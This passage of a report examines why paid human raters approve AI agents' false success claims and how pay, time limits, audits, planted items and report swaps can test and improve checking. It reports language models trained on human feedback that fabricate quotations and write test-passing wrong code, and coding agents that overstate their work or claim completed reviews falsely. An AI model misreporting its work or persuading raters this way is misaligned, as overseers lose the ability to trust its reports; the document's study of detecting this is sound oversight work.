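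| Setup | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks but got better at making their work look correct. When answering questions, they made up or cherry-picked quotations and argued more consistently for the wrong answer. In programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

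People accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they were still trying. In the question task, they used the full three minutes before and after the training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues had also removed careless people beforehand. They dropped 10 of the 45 people they first hired for the question task, including some who just agreed with the model, and 10 of the 20 programmers. Raters who hadn't been screened this way might have done worse.

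The pay was good, at $3 for three minutes, or $60 an hour, and being right doubled a person's earnings. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes a person could read only about a fifth of a passage, and no bonus would have let them read the rest in that time.

The study can't show whether the short time limit caused the errors, or how many of the wrong answers people would have caught with more time. Everyone had the same limit and the same pay terms, so there is no group with 20 minutes, or without a bonus, to compare them with. The study does show that a bonus for accuracy may not be enough when time is short.

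The programming payments also suggest that people don't always choose the answer that pays most. A student who claimed full certainty earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. Even with a 50% chance of being right, claiming full certainty earned $5 on average and claiming 75% earned $3. Yet the extra approvals of wrong programs came mainly at 75%. The students apparently reported something closer to what they believed even though it paid less, so a model that assumes raters maximize their pay would mispredict their answers.

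### The challenge to Wen and colleagues

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this study and found serious problems in its code. In the question task, the training process cut each passage to about a tenth of its length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough of the passage to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to be persuasive.

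They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at around 50%. The reward model's score went up because the answers got better, which is the opposite of the original result.

This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, but it has gaps. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part of the study with people. When they put the cuts back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy didn't return, so the cuts alone don't explain that pattern.

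The measurements of people hold up fairly well against Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the training. Whatever produced the persuasive wrong answers, people with three minutes and a good reason to be right accepted most of them. Even before the training, they accepted more than 40% of wrong answers. It is still unclear how often normal training would produce such persuasive wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is hard to accept for a chatbot answering questions about a story, since a developer could easily give the reward model the story. It is more plausible for agents. If a developer trains an agent with a reward model that scores its final report without access to the log, the training has the same flaw as the experiment, where the reward model scored an argument without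 access to the passage.

### Failures missed with the whole run on screen

None of these experiments used agent runs. The best evidence on those comes from a project that mainly aimed to build an automated judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators judge 106 runs of a web-browsing agent, with at least two people per run. The annotators practiced on ten runs with known answers, then went through each run and decided whether it had succeeded. Afterward they saw the automated judge's verdict and reasoning, and could change their minds.

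The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the judge, but one described going back to the screenshots and finding that the judge was right. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result and missed a cheaper car visible in the list. In another, the agent listed services for a UPS location, but those services appeared in none of the screenshots. They sounded like normal UPS services, and the annotator had accepted them based on background knowledge.

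The evidence of both failures was on the screen, but an annotator who was trying to do the job well overlooked it because the work seemed methodical. This differs slightly from accepting the agent's claim at face value, since the annotator did look at the run, but the result was the same.

Rosset and colleagues also asked an expert to re-judge 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 agent runs that experts had labeled for research. The original annotators had marked all 30 as successful, but the expert considered 8 of them failures.

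The paper calls this a false positive rate of about 27%, but the expert measured the share of approvals that were wrong. A false positive rate is normally the share of failed runs that people approve. The 27% therefore can't be compared directly with the 41% or 65% in Wen and colleagues' study, which are shares of wrong answers that people approved. Among the AgentRewardBench runs in which the agent stopped on its own, the annotators approved 312 and rejected 283. If 27% of the approvals were wrong and all the rejections were right, the annotators approved roughly 23% of the failed runs.

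Even the 27% is very uncertain. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Some of the eight cases may also be disagreements about what counts as success, because the expert was applying Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines. In the published example, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and it opened one with a phone screenshot. That looks like a real failure, but a hurried or generous annotator could easily accept it as a success. The figure also doesn't come from a comparison of different pay or time limits, so it can't show that either one caused the errors.

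### Other reasons raters miss false claims

If a vendor's raters approve many failed runs, low pay and short time limits are only two of the possible causes, and the others would call for different remedies. The table lists the expected effects of each cause, but nobody has tested them on agent runs.

| Why the rater misses the false claim | Bonus for accuracy | More paid time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs the rater too much money | Helps if it covers the loss | Helps |
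| The time limit is too short for a check | Helps little | Helps |
| The rater lacks the skill | Helps little | Helps little |
| The rater can't see the log or the output | No effect | No effect |
| The guidelines give credit for confident or tidy work | Could make it worse | Helps little |
| The rater trusts fluent text | May help | Helps if the rater spends it on the evidence |

Lack of skill is hard to separate from lack of time. Wen and colleagues' students were experienced Python programmers, but they approved 29.6% of the wrong programs even before the models were trained for approval. In the pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They may not have known which harder cases to try, or may not have had time to write tests for them.

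Lack of access to the evidence is easier to rule out, because the vendor knows what it shows its raters. Lack of access can't explain the errors in these studies, because the people judging answers had the passage and the annotators of web-browsing runs had the screenshots.

A rater can follow the vendor's guidelines correctly and still give an approval that is useless to the developer. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to judge separately whether the agent had worked well and whether it had achieved the user's goal. An agent that does everything right but can't get past a login page should pass on conduct and fail on outcome. If a form asks only how well the agent performed, a careful rater will approve some runs that didn't achieve the user's goal. Annotators also agreed less often on conduct (72.8% of the time) than on outcome (79.6%). A bonus for accuracy could make matters worse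 by rewarding raters for more closely following a guideline that ignores the outcome.

Trust in fluent text probably contributes to most of these results. It would explain why people's attitudes to AI mattered so much in Beck and colleagues' experiment. One of Wen and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The hotel reviews suggest that this trust and time pressure make each other worse. The time limit did the most damage when the AI's verdict came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, which would write equally fluent explanations for either verdict. An agent's final report is also fluent and reads much the same whether or not the work succeeded, and many raters read it with a timer running.

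## How to tell whether raters are checking

A rater who skips the check and one who checks but misses the problem submit the same approval, so a vendor needs more evidence than the verdict to tell them apart. The four tests below can provide it and are listed from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity records | Whether the rater opened the evidence and had time to look at it | Whether the rater understood it |
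| Planted items | How often raters approve failed runs that claim success | Why they approve them |
| Report swap | How much the verdict depends on the final report | Whether pay or time limits are the reason |
| Randomized terms | Whether different pay or time limits change what raters catch | Whether the effect lasts |

### Activity records

Rating software can record when a rater opens the log, opens the output and submits a verdict. The vendor can then time a skilled person on similar runs to find the shortest possible check, and compare the rater's time with that. For the billing-service report, the shortest check might be the three-minute search for five files. A rater who approved the report after 40 seconds without opening the log almost certainly accepted it without checking.

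Click records helped identify a similar shortcut in forecasting. In *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) studied 547 people paid to predict political events. The website had a chart of the average forecast so far, which workers could copy instead of doing research. Workers looked at the chart 76,126 times, more often than at anything except the task instructions. The researchers grouped workers by their sequences of clicks, without using data on their accuracy, and found a group whose work was poor by several measures.

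A rater who records short times may still be checking carefully. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports median annotation times of 108 to 418 seconds per pair of stories. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast annotator, an English major and professional reader, partly because leaving them out changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points. That small change suggests the results didn't depend on this annotator, but it doesn't show whether the annotator read every story carefully.

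People also get faster with practice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and annotators were no faster or slower on the posts they disagreed about. Breaks, by contrast, lengthen recorded times. The annotators for *Error Span Annotation* (2024) took breaks of up to several hours, which made their times hard to interpret.

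Beyond the minimum time, spending longer is weak evidence of a good check. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy when people reviewed emissions figures. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and the same on those they misjudged. After adjusting for other differences between people, the researchers found that those who took longer accepted fewer incorrect figures but rejected more correct ones.

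The records can also miss work. The Mercor worker who switched off his time tracker would look faster than he was. Other raters may check outside the rating tool. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) recorded the screens of 14 people judging web agents' answers. In about a quarter of the cases they judged correctly with the standard display, participants went straight to a browser and redid the task. A vendor that looked only at whether they had opened the log would flag them for skipping the check.

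Raters can also open everything and still miss the failure. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, people saw a flowchart of the agent's actions with screenshots. They recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong, despite spending about seven minutes on each, including time thinking aloud. Several said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running checks too general to expose them.

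Some projects combine several warning signs. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for judging videos, looked for workers who were consistently among the fastest 10%, disagreed with nearly everyone on easy cases, or did very badly where most people did well. The team manually reviewed workers with more than one of these signs and excluded 227 in total. For agent ratings, the first two signs could mislead, because there is always a fastest 10% even if everybody checks, and a rater who disagrees with the rest may be the only one who read the log.

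Monitoring also intrudes on raters' privacy. Matsui and colleagues' system could record hundreds of kinds of action, but a vendor needs only a few timestamps to see whether a rater opened the log before approving a run. Screenshots and keystroke counts add little evidence of checking while revealing much more about the rater. It makes sense to tell raters what the software records, and to treat a suspicious record as a reason to review some of their ratings, not as proof of carelessness.

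### Planted items

A planted item is a run that the vendor mixes into ordinary work, already knowing its outcome. To measure how often raters accept false claims, the vendor plants failed runs in which the agent claims success. Suppose 100 raters each judge one of these runs, and 62 approve. The 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 52% to 71%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to detect a five-point drop under a new policy. With 400 ratings and the same 62% approval, the interval narrows to about 57% to 67%.

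Results for a single rater are much less certain. If someone approves six of ten planted failures, the interval for their false acceptance rate is about 31% to 83%. *Counting the Bandages* uses a standard formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), for the highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence after k tests without an error. By this formula, a rater who has correctly rejected 20 planted failures in a row could still have a false acceptance rate of 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct rejections in a row.

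The vendor also has to plant runs that really succeeded, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every failure. Raters' verdicts contain some information about the work if they approve 62% of failures and 95% of successes, but none if they approve 62% of both.

A single accuracy score can hide an increase in the number of errors raters accept. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to correct flagged errors made people accept more wrong figures, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct ones. A vendor that looked only at overall accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

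Planted items stop working if raters can recognize them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can jointly identify a small set of test questions and answer those more carefully. Raters can also infer the expected answer from file details. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a diagnostic test given to 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously before, which found a systematic pattern in their answers. The paper recommends making sure that a test video's metadata doesn't correspond to the expected answer. Raters could recognize a planted agent run by an old date, an unusual folder name or an outdated version of the agent.

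The same researchers then planted two sets of test videos, one to filter out bad submissions and the other to measure the accuracy of the rest. They rejected 38.8% of submissions using the first set, and the remaining participants passed the hidden questions in the second set 97.5% of the time. The sets need to be separate because anyone who passes the filter has, by definition, done well on its questions.

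*DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) describes another common quality test, which gives a worker the same task twice and compares the answers. A rater who approves everything would give the same answer both times, so the test isn't useful here.

A vendor can avoid the problem of recognizable items by auditing a random sample of ordinary approvals. *Counting the Bandages* recommends auditing finished work blind, so the auditor shouldn't see anything that shows who did it or how. But this audit measures the share of approvals that are wrong, rather than the share of failures that raters approve. If 30% of runs fail, and raters approve 62% of the failures and 95% of the successes, about 22% of their approvals are wrong. That figure could drop because the agent improved, even if the raters checked no more than before.

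### Establishing the true outcome

If the vendor is wrong about a planted item, it will count a correct rating as a mistake. One of the safest ways to know the outcome is to create the fault deliberately. For each defect planted in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues listed every file and line needed to identify it. They confirmed that a model reported the defect when given only those files and stopped reporting it once they removed the defect, and that every listed file was necessary.

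The benchmark's runs in which the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review are natural candidates for planted failures. The runs that touched every file would be less reliable as planted successes. One line per file was enough to count, so a careful rater might be right to reject some of them.

For ordinary runs, people have to judge the outcome, and a third annotator can break ties, as in Rosset and colleagues' project. Even expert labels need checking, since that project found failures among runs that experts had marked as successful. Benchmarks can make the opposite error and mark successful runs as failed. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors and ambiguities in an airline customer-service benchmark lowered one measure of agents' performance by nearly 50%. A rater who approves a run that such a benchmark marked as failed may well be right.

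Some runs don't have a single correct verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had planned to score every judgment as right or wrong, but realized during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for several tasks. Leaving such runs out makes the test fairer to raters but also easier than their ordinary work, where they may accept more false claims than the test suggests.

A vendor with thousands of runs will probably want software to label them, but an October 2026 audit shows how labeling can go wrong even when the software works as designed. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Because the researchers had introduced the errors, they knew the correct results and could follow what the agents did with the wrong ones.

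One of their detectors tried to identify when an agent had checked a calculation by looking for a repeat of it. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without using the calculator again. The detector found no repeat and recorded that the agent hadn't checked, although the agent had avoided the error. Depending on the model, agents silently replaced the wrong value in 10% to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell what had happened to it.

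The rule also gave credit for checks that never happened. When agents got stuck in a loop and repeated the same calculation, the detector counted the repeats as verification. A human reviewer agreed with the detector on 67 of 81 runs, but most of those runs contained no checking, so agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.29). In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had given too much credit.

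People found the question hard too. Two annotators who couldn't see the detector's labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other. But on every run, both agreed with the software about whether the final answer was correct.

The detectors were the researchers' own, and other software may do better. But a vendor could easily make the same mistake when choosing planted items. Suppose an agent says it double-checked its figures, and a detector labels the claim true because the agent got stuck in a loop. A rater who reads the log and rejects the claim would then fail the test. Claims that raters can check against the log, such as which files the agent opened, make better test items than claims that it "verified" something. Even then, someone should check the evidence for the label before the vendor uses it to judge raters.

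Infrastructure problems can also produce false labels. On the audit's chemistry questions, one model scored 52% when runs that failed because of a server problem counted as wrong answers, and 97% when the researchers excluded those runs.

### Swapping the final report

Planted items measure how often raters approve failed runs, but not whether the agent's claim persuaded them. To test that, a vendor can take one failed run and write different final reports for it. All raters get the same instruction, log and output, and the vendor randomly assigns each of them one of the reports.

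Smyth and colleagues found three kinds of final report on incomplete reviews, and these would work well here. For the billing-service run, the agent claims in a confident report that it reviewed all 100 files. In a silent report, it presents the risks without mentioning how many files it read. In a candid report, it admits that it opened only 62. Suppose raters approve the run 60% of the time with the confident report, 50% with the silent one and 20% with the candid one.

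The 40-point difference in approval between the confident and candid versions shows how much weight raters give to the report. The admission lowers approval by 30 points, while the false claim raises it by only 10. So these raters mostly fail to find the problem unless the agent points it out, and they don't seem especially impressed by confidence.

A small difference doesn't always mean raters are checking. They might approve 90% of the failed runs whichever report they see, perhaps because the output looks polished. The vendor therefore has to look at the approval rates as well as the difference between them.

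The rating form should cover only whether the agent completed the task. If raters can also give credit for honesty, even someone who checks everything should score the candid version higher. A large difference in scores may also partly reflect sensible behavior, because an admission helps a rater see where to look.

A log message such as "all files reviewed" could mislead even a rater who sees the candid report. The vendor can avoid this by choosing runs without such messages or editing the messages to match each report. It should also give each rater only one version of a run and keep all these ratings out of the agent's training data.

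No published study seems to have done this with raters paid to judge agents' runs. It would take fairly little work, since a vendor could reuse its planted items and would only have to rewrite the final reports.

### Randomizing pay and time limits

None of these tests can show that pay or time limits cause raters to accept false claims. Suppose raters with a 15-minute limit approve 60% of planted failures, and raters with a 40-minute limit approve 45%. The limit may be the reason, but the vendor may also have given the longer limit to its best raters or to an easier project. To find out, the vendor has to randomly assign similar raters to the two limits and give both groups the same items. It can test the effect of pay in the same way, for example by comparing a piece rate with hourly pay.

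The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and p̄ is their average, each group needs about

(1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

ratings. This gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 60% to 45%, it comes to 173 ratings per group. For a fall from 60% to 55%, it comes to about 1,530. The report swap needs far fewer if the effect is large: to detect a difference between 60% and 20%, about 23 ratings per version are enough.

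These figures assume that each rating comes from a different person. Someone who trusts one final report will probably trust the next, so several ratings from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. To account for this, the vendor has to multiply the number of ratings by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items each rater judges and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With 20 items per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and each group needs about 500 ratings, from 26 raters. If the correlation is 0.3, each group needs nearly 1,160 ratings, from 58 raters.

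The design effect also matters for planted items. If the 100 ratings in the earlier example came from ten raters with a correlation of 0.1, the interval around 62% would widen from 52%–71% to about 48%–74%.

Beck and colleagues planned for this when they tested bonuses, estimating a design effect of 1.25 from earlier work with similar tables and calculating that they needed at least 2,750 people. They also varied three conditions at once, so every participant contributed to all three comparisons. A vendor could do the same with pay and time limits by randomly assigning raters to four groups, one for each combination of two pay schemes and two time limits.

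Small studies can easily miss a useful effect. In the *HANSEL* study, people were right 75.0% of the time with the standard display and 82.1% of the time with a new one, but Zhang and colleagues had only 56 judgments for each display and couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. Their statistical model allowed for differences between people and between tasks, and a vendor's analysis should too.

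Raters who quit can distort the comparison. If careful raters leave the group with the 15-minute limit because they can't finish in time, the remaining ratings will reflect both how the limit changes people's behavior and who stays. A vendor may care about both effects, but it should report how many people left each group. Raters may also compare terms in a shared chat, and those with worse terms may be annoyed enough to work differently.

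Giving every rater both sets of terms, in random order, avoids paying some people less for the whole experiment. It also usually takes fewer raters, because the vendor can compare each person's work under the two sets of terms. But raters who get used to skipping the log under the short limit may keep skipping it when the limit gets longer.

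## How to change pay, time limits and audits so that checking pays

A rater will check a claim when checking reduces their expected penalty by more than it reduces their earnings. In the earlier example, with a $6 fee, a 6-minute approval and a 30-minute check, a check costs the rater $24 in earnings, and the penalty has to exceed $2,000 to make checking worthwhile. Few vendors could impose a penalty that large, so the terms have to change, and every change costs the buyer something.

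### Paying for the time a check takes

Raising the fee without changing anything else makes a 30-minute check even less worthwhile for the rater. At $12 per run, a minute of quick approvals earns $2 instead of $1, a check costs the rater $48, and the penalty has to exceed $4,000 for checking to pay. A higher fee may still keep careful raters from quitting, and it gives all raters more to lose if they are fired.

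Setting the fee by the length of the run is fairer to careful raters but still rewards skimming. Suppose the fee covers a full check at $25 an hour, so a run that takes 15 minutes to check pays $6.25 and one that takes an hour pays $25. A careful rater earns $25 an hour on both. A rater who approves either one in 6 minutes earns $62.50 an hour on the short runs and $250 an hour on the long ones. This attracts skimmers to the long runs, which most need a check, especially if raters can choose their tasks.

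Such fees are also easy to set too low. For *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which people mark the passages that justify an answer, the researchers paid $1.50 per document for one set of texts. The work took 21 minutes on average, so people earned about $4.30 an hour, which the researchers hadn't intended.

Hourly pay without a cap avoids both problems. A 30-minute check at $25 an hour costs the buyer $12.50, about twice the $6 fee, but the rater no longer loses money by doing it.

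Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for AI developers who buy human data, recommends starting with hourly pay for much the same reason. It argues that people paid a fixed price per task rush through the instructions, take shortcuts and pick the easiest tasks. The price also has to change whenever the instructions do, and Mercor expects them to change within a month. Saving 10% on data also gains a developer little if poor data forces it to retrain the model.

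This is a vendor's argument, and the guide gives no measurements to support it. Mercor takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so slower work and higher rates both increase its income. The guide partly discloses this, saying that vendors paid this way may recommend overqualified people.

Mercor also admits that hourly raters have no incentive to work efficiently, so the buyer pays for slow work too. It suggests hiring people with known backgrounds, keeping them interested, and looking into anyone whose times are far from normal. It also lists the option of capping paid time per task, but warns that this discourages people from taking complex tasks. For agent ratings, the complex tasks would include the runs with the longest logs.

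Monitoring how long raters take can bring back the pressure to rush that hourly pay was meant to remove, as Mercor's workers have found with its shrinking time targets. A vendor that wants raters to check agents' claims should compare each rater's time with the length of the agent's run, and ask about times that are too short as well as too long.

### Asking for evidence

A vendor can also slow down unchecked approvals by asking raters to cite the log line or part of the output that supports their verdict. Suppose finding something that looks convincing raises the time for an unchecked approval from 6 minutes to 20. Unchecked approvals then earn 30 cents a minute instead of $1, and a full check takes only 10 minutes longer. Checking costs the rater $3 in lost earnings instead of $24, and the penalty needed falls from $2,000 to $250. If the vendor also raises the chance of an audit from 5%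 to 20%, the penalty needed falls to about $63.

The table shows how sensitive this is to the details. Each row keeps the $6 fee unless it says otherwise.

| Terms | Cost of the check to the rater | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $24 | over $2,000 |
| Fee raised to $12 | $48 | over $4,000 |
| Evidence required | $3 | over $250 |
| Evidence required, and citing it adds 5 minutes to an honest check | $4.50 | over $375 |
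| Evidence required, but a chatbot finds it in 2 minutes | $16.50 | over $1,375 |
| Evidence required, with 20% audits | $3 | over $63 |

The form has to ask for evidence for approvals as well as rejections, so that rejecting a run doesn't cost the rater more.

Careful raters need more time too, and the buyer has to pay for it. *ER-Test* (2022), a study of language models trained on human explanations, paid 25 cents for a label alone and 35 cents for a label with the words that supported it, based on rough estimates of the time each took. Marking the evidence didn't make people agree more about the label (a kappa of 0.70, against 0.74 without it). The texts were short and the researchers had already removed careless workers, so there may have been little to improve. But the main benefit of asking for evidence may be that it makes shortcuts slower, rather than that it makes careful people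 more accurate.

The biggest threat to this remedy is that a rater can paste the log into a chatbot and ask for a line that supports approval. If that takes two minutes, most of the benefit disappears, as the table shows. Banning chatbots is unlikely to be enough, since at least one Mercor worker used them despite a ban.

Software can reject an invented citation by searching the log for the quoted line. It can also reject lines in which the agent merely describes its own work. A genuine line that doesn't prove the claim is much harder to detect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, the agent reported that a website's live version was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the log was for an older version of the code. In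 another, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done".

A rater could cite the health result or the 225 tests and believe that the evidence supported approval. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 such claims and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had accomplished, often alongside real edits and passing checks. So asking raters to "cite a line that supports your verdict" is probably too loose. Asking "Which version of the code did the health check test?" would be better, because the rater has to look up a particular fact.

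No single line can support a claim that an agent covered everything. For the billing-service report, the form could require the rater to say where the agent opened each of five files, chosen at random from the 100. The answers aren't in the final report, and software can check them. The rater therefore has to do the three-minute search that exposes the false claim 91% of the time, even if they hadn't planned to check. A chatbot could also do the search, but the vendor has no reason to object if its answers are right.

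### Audits and penalties

Audits are expensive if the auditor repeats the whole check. At $50 an hour, a 30-minute audit costs $25. Auditing 5% of runs adds an average of $1.25 per run, and auditing 20% adds $5, nearly as much as the original fee.

Experienced raters can do some of this work for less. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes a dataset of questions and answers about images. The researchers first reviewed workers' submissions themselves, but this took so long that they chose several outstanding workers and paid them 40 cents per submission to give detailed feedback. These reviewers covered about one task in fifty, so the average cost was less than a cent per task. Workers whose quality dropped lost access to the job.

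A 2% audit rate may be enough when a shortcut saves little time or the job is valuable. But with the evidence requirement and a $6 fee, a 2% rate would need a penalty of more than $625 to work. Auditors can take the same shortcuts as the raters they audit, so it makes sense to pay them by the hour and hide the original verdict from them.

Penalties also fall on careful raters, because even a full check misses some false claims. Suppose each check misses 20% of them, and a vendor audits 20% of runs and pays a weekly bonus of $63 to each rater it doesn't catch approving a false claim. A rater who fully checks 80 runs in a week still has a 62% chance of losing the bonus, and after losing it has no further reason to be careful that week. Deducting a smaller amount for each mistake works better. The vendor can raise base pay to cover a careful rater's average loss, which would be 75 cents per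 run if each mistake cost $63.

*How Humans Help LLMs* supports this with a mathematical model that compares an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. For each scheme, it calculates how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could see the rater's effort directly. With n scored items, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) under the all-or-nothing bonus and as 1/n under steadily rising pay. Going from 25 items to 100 therefore cuts the shortfall to about two-fifths of its size under the bonus and to about a quarter under rising pay. These rates apply as n gets large, so the figures are only a guide, but the result fits the intuition that a rater with a pass mark will aim just above it.

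*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using a few tens to a hundred items with known answers, and warns that annotators can exploit a smaller set. If a rater spends 30 minutes scoring each agent run at $25 an hour, 50 runs cost $625 per rater. In the paper's experiment with 90 annotators, realistic test questions separated good annotators from bad ones better than questions with an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option".

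### Bonuses for caught false claims

A vendor can pay raters for each false claim they catch instead of penalizing approvals. With the evidence requirement, a check costs the rater $3 and finds a false claim in 24% of runs, so the bonus has to exceed $12.50 per catch for checking to pay. That adds about $3 to the average cost of a run. The vendor also has to confirm each catch, which should be quick if the rater has cited the line that contradicts the report.

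If the vendor pays a bonus like this without penalizing wrong rejections, raters can earn more by rejecting every run without checking. They would collect the bonus on 30% of runs, more than the 24% a careful rater catches. In this example, deducting about $5.40 for each wrong rejection would cancel the gain. Requiring raters to cite a contradiction also helps, because a true report shouldn't contain one.

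Like the penalty, the bonus has to grow as false claims become rarer. If only 1% of claims are false, raters need a bonus of more than $375 for each one they catch. The buyer can reduce this amount by planting failed runs among the ordinary ones. If 10% of the items are planted failures that claim success, the necessary bonus drops to about $34, but the buyer gets no new ratings from a tenth of the rater time it pays for.

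Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) discuss a similar bonus in *Incentive-Tuning*, a guide for researchers who study how people make decisions with AI. They reviewed 97 papers and found that most gave no reason for the amounts paid, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Their guide has five steps: decide what behavior to encourage, set fair base pay, design any bonus, ask participants about it, and consider whether it worked.

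Kaur and colleagues recommend testing the terms on a small group first. They warn that large bonuses don't guarantee better work and that heavy penalties may drive people away. In one worked example, they consider paying extra for right answers when the AI is wrong, but decide against it because the study was meant to measure how much people naturally rely on AI. That objection doesn't apply to a vendor, which wants to change that behavior.

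The guide's advice is sensible but largely untested. Kaur and colleagues applied it to two published studies but didn't rerun them with the new terms. They also found that only five of the 97 papers described how researchers had explained the incentives to participants. In one of those five, a comprehension test included a question about the pay scheme. A vendor could easily do the same, and probably should, because an audit can't influence raters who don't know about it.

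### Showing raters what they missed

A 2021 study by Hettiachchi and colleagues is the closest test of several of these remedies. Workers drew boxes around faces in photographs that each showed between one and 14 faces. The standard pay was 16 cents for photographs with up to seven faces and 44 cents for the rest. The researchers scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by how well they matched the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero.

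| Terms | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard pay | 73.7 |
| Pay matched to the number of faces in each picture | 69.1 |
| Low base pay, with a bonus for each face labeled correctly | 59.5 |
| Feedback on test pictures, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 |
| Feedback on test pictures, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 |
| Improved feedback, with bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Matching pay to effort made the work worse. The pay-by-faces group could see the price of each picture before choosing it, and they chose the highest-paying ones first. The bonus group was guaranteed only 4 cents, and the researchers suspect that people didn't want to do a lot of work without being sure of the money. These results are a reason to test fees based on run length before relying on them, though neither proves that such fees would fail.

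The method that worked was visible gold, in which workers learned after some pictures that they had just done a test and saw exactly which faces they had missed. Whether the vendor backed this up with a warning or a bonus made no clear difference. In the improved version, workers got more tests at the start and fewer later, with about 11 in the first 100 pictures. They could see their current accuracy and how it affected their pay. Workers who failed a test got another one immediately, and repeated failure could get them blocked. Workers in this version took slightly less time per picture than the standard group.

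The improved version changed several things at once, so it's hard to know which helped. Some workers also left once they ran into the tests, so part of the gain may have come from losing careless people rather than from improving anyone, though a vendor might be happy with either.

For agent ratings, the software could reveal a planted failure right after the rater approves it and show the log lines that contradict the final report. Even raters who accept every claim would then learn that some are false. Finding a missing file in a log is somewhat like finding a small face in a crowd, but assessing an agent's work takes far more judgment than drawing a box, so the gain may not be the same size. Hettiachchi and colleagues also warn that browser plugins can help workers share visible test items, so the vendor would need a steady supply of new ones.

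### Why paying raters to match one another fails

A vendor can pay agreement bonuses without knowing the right answer, but a rater who checks while the others accept every final report earns fewer of them. Liu and Chen find that a requester can get the same effect for less money by comparing each worker with the majority instead of with one colleague, though this doesn't help if the majority has copied the final report.

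Some schemes address this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If both approve everything, they agree 100% of the time, but chance would produce the same result, so their score is zero.

This doesn't help much when raters copy the agent's final report instead of approving every run. Suppose agents claim success in 70% of runs and admit failure in 30%, and 30% of the success claims are false. Raters who all copy the report always agree, and subtracting the 58% agreement expected by chance gives them a score of 0.42. If they all check and catch 80% of the false claims, they score about 0.43. With a $10 bonus, that difference is worth only about 11 cents per run. A rater who starts checking while the others copy the report scores just 0.32.

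*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), which compares ways of rewarding honest evaluations, describes the existence of such low-effort signals as a strong criticism of agreement schemes. It notes that the proof by Gao and colleagues relies on the assumption that people who make no effort all see exactly the same signal. This assumption is realistic when raters judge an agent's work, because those who don't check it all read the same final report.

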